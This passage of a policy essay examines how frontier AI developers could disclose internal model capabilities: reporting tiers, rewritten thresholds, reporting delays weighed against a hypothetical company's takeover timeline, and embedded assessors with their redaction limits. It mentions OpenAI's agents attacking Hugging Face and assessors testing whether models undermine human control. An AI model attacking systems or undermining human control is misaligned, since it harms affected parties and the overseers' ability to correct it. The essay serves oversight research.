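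Tiers can therefore make close rivals look far apart and distant rivals look close. The first mistake may help, since companies that know they are nearly level have the most reason to cut back on safety. The second could do harm. The company at 161 would know from exact scores that it was far behind the leader, but with tiers it would see a 15% chance that the two were within two points of each other.

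Test error can also put a model in the wrong tier. If the typical error is two points, a model whose true level is 158 has about a 16% chance of scoring 160 or more and being placed in the higher tier.

Tiers are a bigger problem for an overseer looking for a dangerous lead, because they can hide it. If the company with the model at 179 also has the best public model, at 161, its report would put both in the same tier, and nobody would see a gap of more than a year. A lead that large usually crosses a tier boundary. If it is equally likely to start anywhere in a tier, an 18-point lead crosses one nine times out of ten. But a ten-point lead, worth almost nine months, crosses one only half the time, and a harmless four-point lead does so one time in five.

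Narrower tiers would reveal more leads. With a boundary every five points, any lead of five points or more would be visible, but rivals would also know each other's level to within about four months of progress.

It would be better to base the tiers on a company's lead than on its model's capability level. A company could report whether its best internal model was more than seven points, or half a year, ahead of the best public model from any developer. This would reveal every lead above that threshold, whatever the public model's score. If the company reported a lead above the threshold, rivals could test the public model, find that it scored 161, and work out that the internal one was above 168, but not how far above. If it reported a smaller lead, they could place its model between 161 and 168, which they could probably have guessed anyway.

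### When crossing a boundary is news

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Both statements could be true, because one was about a single model and the other about where the company's research was heading.

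Soon after the filing, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times, reported that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, had criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Rivals learned from the filing that Anthropic expected AI to double the pace of progress, which is arguably more alarming than a test score, but nobody outside the company learned how capable any particular model was.

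The date of a crossing can also reveal too much. If the company at 162 had announced its new tier on the day its model reached 160, the company at 158 would have known it was exactly two points behind. A tier hides a model's level only if some time passes between the crossing and the report.

News of a crossing could also lead a company to be more careful. Anthropic promises in its policy to delay development as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. That evidence is hard to get while competitors keep their internal models' levels secret. If each competitor had to report whether it had reached the same threshold, Anthropic and everyone else would know much better whether the promise applied.

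### Stopping short and testing less

A boundary between tiers gives developers a reason to stay just below it. They can do this without slowing down, by improving their models only in skills the test doesn't cover or by testing them less thoroughly.

Weak testing can happen without bad intentions. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability. But if those techniques added five points, a model that could score 163 would score 158 without them and be reported in the lower tier. A company that wanted the lower tier would have little reason to correct the mistake.

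One remedy is to require developers to show that a model is below a boundary, instead of waiting for a test to show that it is above. Anthropic adopted a rule like this in 2024, but by February 2026 it found that confidently ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked, so it wrote a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. A law could likewise put a model in the higher tier whenever the evidence is unclear.

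### Boundaries that go out of date

A secret lead would be easiest to hide in the top tier. If 180 is the last boundary, models at 181 and 230 would be reported in the same tier. At 14 points a year, a company at 161 would pass 180 in about 16 months, or in about eight months at twice that pace. The law would need to add new boundaries automatically, for example every 20 points, because a legislature might not agree on a new one in that time.

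Boundaries based on tasks or tests also become outdated. A threshold at which AI writes most of a developer's code might once have seemed sensible, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems.

Training compute is easier to measure, but as methods improve, developers can build equally dangerous models with less of it. In a legislative proposal published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggested covering developers above a certain level of training compute and of spending or revenue. Because methods are improving, it suggested that a capability threshold might be added later.

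The meaning of a tier's label can also change over time. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", Axios reported. Mowshowitz points out that these terms seem to have no strict definition, so the conclusion depends partly on impressions. If a developer reported capability as "moderate" or "high" without strictly defining those terms, a change of tier might mean only that its staff had changed how they used the words.

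### Companies that rewrite their thresholds

Anthropic's August risk report covered two thresholds that the company had changed since its previous report. On May 26, it had rewritten the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to more closely track the danger it was worried about. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold if it could replace the few hundred leading specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing such weapons. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help.

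Anthropic changed the research threshold on July 8, a week before the August report's assessment date for its models. It decided that AI greatly speeding up research would not meet the threshold if overall progress stayed level or slowed, arguing that the trend might well continue without accelerating in that case. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI ever faster, and admitted that this had been hard to define.

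The reason is sensible, but the new wording could miss a growing lead. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 5 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 14. Progress is nearly three times as fast as it would have been without AI, yet the company has not met this part of the threshold. A rival facing the same slowdown without comparable AI would fall behind by nine points a year.

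An earlier change shows how much can depend on a threshold's wording. The policy had described AI that would "compress two years" of past progress into one, and readers asked whether doubling researchers' productivity would also count. On April 2, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities. Five days later, it revealed that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average, which would have crossed the threshold under the reading it had just ruled out. Anthropic had a good argument for its choice, since doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress. But its staff had been using the model since February, so a sceptic might wonder whether Anthropic chose the reading with that result in mind.

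Anthropic's duty to arrange an outside review without a request from the Trust depends on the research threshold, so moving the threshold also changes when that duty applies. Employees and the public can at least see that the rules have changed, because Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes.

Anthropic has been loosening its commitments for some time. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee, notes that the company could always revise the policy, including its key commitments.

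Mowshowitz expects any frontier developer to change a threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act cautiously when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to do so, especially when they are about to cross the relevant threshold.

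If a regulator set the tier boundaries, companies couldn't rewrite them, and Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies should eventually judge developers' safety arguments. But the regulator would still have to update the boundaries, perhaps under pressure from the same companies. Developers could be required to report under both the old and new definitions for a year after any change, so that outsiders could tell whether a model had moved to a different tier because its capabilities changed or only because the definition did.

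### Summaries for the public and detail for auditors

Charnock and colleagues suggest varying the level of detail with what a developer is disclosing. They propose four questions about the capabilities of internal models, each with different risks.

| Question | Main risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Is the internal model related to public ones, for example as a fine-tuned version? | Competitors learn about strategy, such as a new training run long before its release | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
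| How does it score on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research? | The tests are expensive and hard to run reliably | Report after major updates, or every 90 days if that is sooner |
| What share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to internal models? | Competitors see a shift towards internal use and speed up their own research | Publish a rough summary, and give sensitive figures to auditors or regulators in confidence |
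| Broadly, how do its abilities differ from those of public models? | They expect little risk or burden | Make this one of the first things to disclose |

This plan mostly blurs information about how a company works. Charnock and colleagues worry about competitive pressure mainly when discussing computing, because a company that suddenly devotes far more computing to internal models is probably automating its research. They are much less worried about test scores, which developers already publish when they release frontier models. Anthropic similarly published Model 2's scores but removed evidence about its research methods.

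A rough figure for the share of computing power a company uses internally would reveal a major shift towards internal use, but not misuse by a small group. Davidson imagines a plotter diverting 1% of computing power, which would not show up if the company rounded its figures to the nearest ten percentage points. Even an exact figure would not show who was using the models or for what.

Charnock and colleagues consider the overall risk of more racing minimal, because regulators and auditors could oversee safety better. Better oversight might make racing less dangerous, but rivals might still speed up. The plan also lets companies decide what to tell the public and what to tell only auditors, until the risks of each disclosure are clearer. A company with a dangerous lead would have a strong reason to call it sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think a developer has little reason to understate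 its models' risks, even if nobody can check at the time, because its written record could later expose it.

### Other ways to blur a result

*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, sorts details of biology tests by who should see them. The public would normally see the general method, the models tested, their accuracy and the overall level of risk. Trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies would also see fuller threat models and detailed analysis. Only the few people who need them would see specific weaknesses in a model, private test sets and details of training data.

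Developers think they can usually publish how well a model scored, even for biological weapons. The danger comes mainly from details that would help someone misuse the model. This is one reason to disclose capability levels for less hazardous skills too.

But the Forum makes an exception when the results are dangerous. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk. Readers could then take missing details as a sign of danger. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a company withholds details for all the dangerous ones and for 5% of the harmless ones. A model with missing details would then have a 69% chance of being dangerous. The company could prevent this inference by publishing the same amount of detail whatever the results.

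Another option is to publish findings about the whole industry without naming any company, much as METR avoided comparisons in its report on four developers. For the four models in the earlier example, an evaluator could publish the average score of 165. But the leader could use its own score of 179 to work out that its rivals averaged 160.3, and so learn that it was well ahead, while the public would learn almost nothing about any lead. Publishing the gap between the best model and the next best, 17 points in this case, would be more useful because the public would know that some company had a large lead, though not which one.

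The simplest option is for a company to state whether an internal model is a big advance. Anthropic already does this for models it announces. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it wrote that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In its April system card, it described Mythos Preview's test results as a "striking leap". Legislators can understand such statements without knowing how an index works. But unless someone defines what counts as a leap and which model to use for comparison, a company can choose a comparison that makes its model look ordinary.

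### Which version would reveal a dangerous lead

Davidson's scenario of a company that automates its research gives one way to compare these options. Suppose the best public model stays at 161. In January, the company finishes automating its research and has an internal model at 171. By May, its best internal model is at 203, three years of progress ahead of the public one.

| What companies must report | What the public learns in January | What the public learns in May |
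|---|---|---|
| Tiers of 20 points | Nothing, because both models are in the same tier | The company's internal model is two tiers ahead |
| The best score in the industry, without a name | Some company is 10 points ahead of public models | Some company is 42 points ahead |
| Whether AI can replace the company's researchers | It can | Nothing new |
| The company's lead over the best public model, in half-year steps | At least half a year | Three years |

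By May, even very wide tiers would reveal the lead. The differences between reporting methods matter most in January, when outsiders would still have time to arrange inspections but tiers based on a model's level would reveal nothing and an industry-wide score would not identify the company. Reporting the lead in half-year steps gives an early warning and also shows the lead growing, which a single yes-or-no answer would not. The answer about researchers gives the reason to expect that growth, so both would be worth requiring.

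The half-year steps would have to apply to each dangerous skill separately. A report based only on Anthropic's general index would have missed Model 2's much larger lead in research ability. Separate reports on AI research, hacking and military technology would be more likely to reveal a specialised model like this. They would also show foreign governments where a company was strongest, though only to within half a year.

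## Reporting late, or to a few recipients first

A disclosure law could let companies wait before publishing a capability level, or require them to tell a few trusted recipients first. A delay makes the information less useful to rivals and thieves, but it also means that the people who might have to stop a power grab hear later. Recipients told in confidence could start examining the capability immediately, but this helps only if the company shows them enough and somebody acts on what they find.

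### Takeover time, response time and shelf life

Whether a reporting delay is safe depends on three lengths of time:

- takeover time, which is how long the leading company needs to turn its lead into power
- response time, which is how long outsiders need to do something effective once they know about the lead
- shelf life, which is how long the news stays useful to rivals

The delay has to last at least as long as the shelf life and end early enough to leave the full response time before the takeover.

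Suppose the takeover time is nine months, the response time is three and the shelf life is four. Outsiders must hear the news within six months, and it is harmless after four, so a delay of four to six months works. If faster progress cuts the takeover time to five months, outsiders must hear within two, while rivals can still use the news. No delay works because the takeover time is shorter than the response time and shelf life combined.

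These three numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The nine months match the time the hypothetical company took to go from automating its research in January to having 10,000 drones by October. With a four-month delay, outsiders would hear in May, just as the company proposed its robot factories. With a six-month delay, they would hear in July and be ready to act in October, with no time to spare.

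DeepSeek's release of its V4 model in April 2026 provides some evidence on shelf life. The company said V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Once a rival has reached a level itself, it gains little from hearing that someone else got there earlier. But if a company's internal model is another three months ahead of the public ones, DeepSeek would need six to nine months to reach its level. If the shelf life is six months, only a delay of exactly six months would work in the example, and if it is longer, no delay would.

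In practice, news loses its value gradually, and a bare capability level gives a foreign rival little help even when the news is fresh. If the three times conflict, it makes sense to publish before the shelf life is over, because an early report does limited harm and one that arrives after a takeover is useless. Long delays also make it harder for companies to slow down together, because each has to trust rivals whose progress it can't see.

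### If research speeds up

Faster AI research would shorten the takeover time, but not proportionally, because factories and military contracts take time however capable the model is. It would shorten the shelf life only if rivals sped up too, since otherwise they would need as long as before to reach the level the leader had reported. The response time would hardly change, because hearings, inspections and court cases depend on people, although officials could use AI to prepare for them.

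The table shows how much research could speed up, from starting points of nine, three and four months, before no reporting delay would work. The limits are somewhat too strict because they were calculated as if the takeover time shrinks in full proportion to the speedup.

| Who speeds up | If a response takes three months | If a response takes two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | 1.7 times | 10 times |
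| Only the leader | 1.3 times | 2 times |

METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already about doubled, and another doubling would exceed both limits in the middle column. Governments can't do much about the takeover time or the shelf life, but they can shorten the response time by authorising inspectors in advance. In this example, early authorisation would help far more than fine-tuning the delay.

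### What should trigger a report

A law also has to specify the event or date from which the reporting deadline is counted. This could be a model's public release, its first internal use, the point at which it crosses a capability threshold, or a fixed calendar date.

Release is the most convenient trigger for a report, because companies already test their models and write system cards at that point. But they are usually in a great hurry to release, so staff would rush any task that held up the launch and probably do it badly. By then the company may also have been using the model internally for months, and someone could already have stolen it. A company would not have to report a model it never released, so this trigger gives it one more reason to keep its best model to itself.

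Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case about safety tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

Requiring companies to report when they first use a model internally would solve the timing problem, but it has drawbacks. If a company had to report before using a model, the rush would be even worse, because its researchers would be waiting for the model. Companies also train and update models continually, so it can be hard to say when a new one came into use. And they would resist describing products they had not yet launched. Letting them report a few months after first use would ease the rush and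 the worry about launches, though the date of first use would still be unclear.

A capability threshold is the reporting trigger most closely tied to the danger. However, companies' present thresholds are too far apart to catch every important advance, and regulators would struggle to choose better ones beforehand. Companies can also rewrite the thresholds they set for themselves, as Anthropic has. METR has acknowledged that transparency rules might encourage developers not to look for risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A company can delay a report tied to a threshold by not running the test, but this wouldn't delay a report due at the end of each quarter.

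If companies report on a fixed schedule, nobody has to decide whether a model is new or important enough to report, and no launch has to wait for a report. But, as with California's summaries, a model can come into use just after one report and go unmentioned until the next. Until then, outsiders have to judge the new model by what they know about the old one. That is reasonable while progress is slow and the company's precautions would also be adequate for the models it might build in the next six months. If progress sped up, reports would have to come more often.

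The best choice is probably a quarterly report with an exception for unusually capable internal models. If a company had used a model for more than a set period, and the model was well ahead of anything the company had released, the next report would have to include it even if the company never planned to release it. "Well ahead" would need a definition, such as a lead of six months.

### How long reports take now

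Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described its models as of July 15 and came out 30 days later. According to METR's *Updates*, METR reviewed the section on misalignment on October 20 and the section on automated research on November 5. An independent view of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research therefore came 113 days after the date the report described. That is nearly the four-month shelf life in the example, although nobody planned the delay. Most of it presumably came from checking, writing and redacting.

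The wait also suggests that a three-month response time is optimistic for anyone without prior knowledge of the company. METR knew the company well and still needed 12 weeks to publish its review of one section.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues proposed that developers update some of their test results at least every 90 days. Suppose a company reported every 90 days and published each report a month after its cut-off date. The public would hear about a model one month after its first use if that use came just before the cut-off date, and four months after if it came just after. The delay would vary by three months, but in the example it can vary by only two, from four months to six. To stay within that range, the company would have to report every two months and publish each report four months after its cut-off date.

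### Giving different recipients different information

Telling a few recipients first avoids some of this conflict, because they can start responding while rivals still know nothing. Suppose the takeover time is five months and a regulator needs three months to respond. A regulator told immediately can wait up to two months before starting, even if the public isn't told until the fourth month.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed an early plan of this kind. Developers would tell only governments how they train their models and what training runs they have planned. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive safety test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities, but a developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

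That plan would protect methods well but would do little to hide capability levels from competitors, because developers would tell each other about dangerous capabilities such as hacking. Kolt and colleagues expected this exchange to improve safety practices, but companies that discovered they were nearly level might instead cut safety work to stay ahead. Reporting to governments and experts first, and to competitors later, would reduce that risk.

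### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's early-2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shows how companies can disclose information to a confidential recipient. METR examined their internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote a single public report, and each company decided which of its own non-public facts METR could reveal there.

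The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made only minor corrections and additions in response. This was more freedom than METR usually had. METR (2026) disclosed that as late as June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

But METR acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold companies firmly to account. Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot silently, for any reason. A company with an alarming lead could have given METR access, read METR's private report and left. Readers would not have known whether the missing company had withdrawn, refused to take part or never been invited.

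Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it left out some interesting details without telling readers. It sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it made some of these choices because it needs good relations with the companies.

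Avoiding comparisons between companies takes little away from an assessment of misalignment, but it removes the main result of capability disclosure, because identifying a secret lead requires comparing one company with the rest. METR was well placed to make that comparison because it had tested internal models from four companies within a month. A future pilot could let METR report the size of the largest lead without naming the company, and could forbid companies from withdrawing silently after testing has begun.

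### What embedded assessors may publish

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's and some right to publish. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September 2026 and compared it to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive such access. Six of them work in the company's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. Anthropic explains that some relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive,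 such as details of its computing power and training.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Some have further terms, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's roundup, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

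| Assessor | What it studies | What it may publish | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, including how much AI speeds up its research | Its conclusions, and whether redactions removed important evidence | Sensitive details; in the November study, anything non-public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affected them | Confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
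| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Findings about released models, and which requests for access OpenAI refused | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers | Confidential information |

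None of the four OpenAI assessments is mainly about how capable the company's internal models are. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model during its six-week pilot, but it can't publish results about that model. OpenAI could therefore keep a lead secret through all four assessments. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic came much closer to addressing internal capability. Although Anthropic redacted it heavily, METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

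An assessor can also check whether a company's redactions are reasonable. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) asked whether each of five redactions fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether any affected METR's own disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property. METR thought the labels appropriate overall, though one of the passages was only commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

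Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense for a hole in a monitoring system, which others could exploit until the company closed it. But a capability lead is not a fault to fix, so a delay justified this way would have no natural end. A law that let companies postpone publication of such findings would need to set a deadline.

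### Talking to employees

Critics think OpenAI's assessors have far less access than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

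OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

Even when Apollo's assessors talk to staff, they can publish what they learn only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings. But if one executive had a private, unmonitored copy of the best model, an employee would be the person most likely to know, and few employees would report that through a channel that alerts the company.

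### Captured, mistaken or ignored

If the public has to rely on a few recipients, a company needs to influence only those few. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, the nonprofit works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Gyges argues that many of these people would not meet the independence standards that apply to accountants.

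Money is probably a smaller problem. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies let it access and use their models for free. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't replace the access companies give it, so it could be reluctant to offend them.

METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public, in its May and November reviews, without losing access, which is real evidence against capture. But both times it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an assessor concludes that a company must stop building a dangerous lead.

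An honest recipient can also be wrong. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If the evidence were public, other researchers could look for mistakes. Cotra argues that nobody can develop good safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. Adding recipients helps less than it seems to, because those who see the same incomplete data might well make the same mistake. If one assessor would miss a dangerous lead 30% of the time, two would both miss it only 9% of the time if their errors were independent, but more often if they tended to make the same errors.

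A recipient who interprets a report correctly may still have no power to act on it. Kolt and colleagues wanted government recipients to have good security, technical skill, the authority to respond and independence. Assessors like METR have the technical skill but no authority over a company. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can challenge executives directly, but it is part of the organisation it oversees.

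A law could deal with this by letting recipients end the delay. For example, an assessor who found that a company's internal model was more than a year ahead of every public one could be allowed to publish only that fact immediately. The company would keep its ordinary secrets, and the public would still have the full time to respond when it mattered most.

### More places to leak

Each recipient also adds to the risk of a leak. If each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, ten recipients would have an 18% chance of at least one. An assessor that works with several developers is an especially attractive target, because a thief who broke in could compare the companies and see which was ahead.

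METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others searched its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. In February, METR (2026) explained that it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to material that only a small internal group can see.

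Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can limit this with measures common in other industries, such as on-site document rooms, temporary accounts and access only to what each person needs.

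These dangers depend heavily on what the recipient knows. An assessor who has read training code could leak methods, which rivals badly want. An official who is told only a capability level could leak nothing more, and that information would lose its value within months. A law that aims only to expose secret leads can therefore allow more recipients than an embedded assessment can.

Governments are the obvious recipients because they have the power to act, but a president could also use news of a lead to take control of the model. Kolt and colleagues suggested several American recipients, including the National Security Council and the White House science office. Both of these answer to the president, so legislators from both parties would need the same report.
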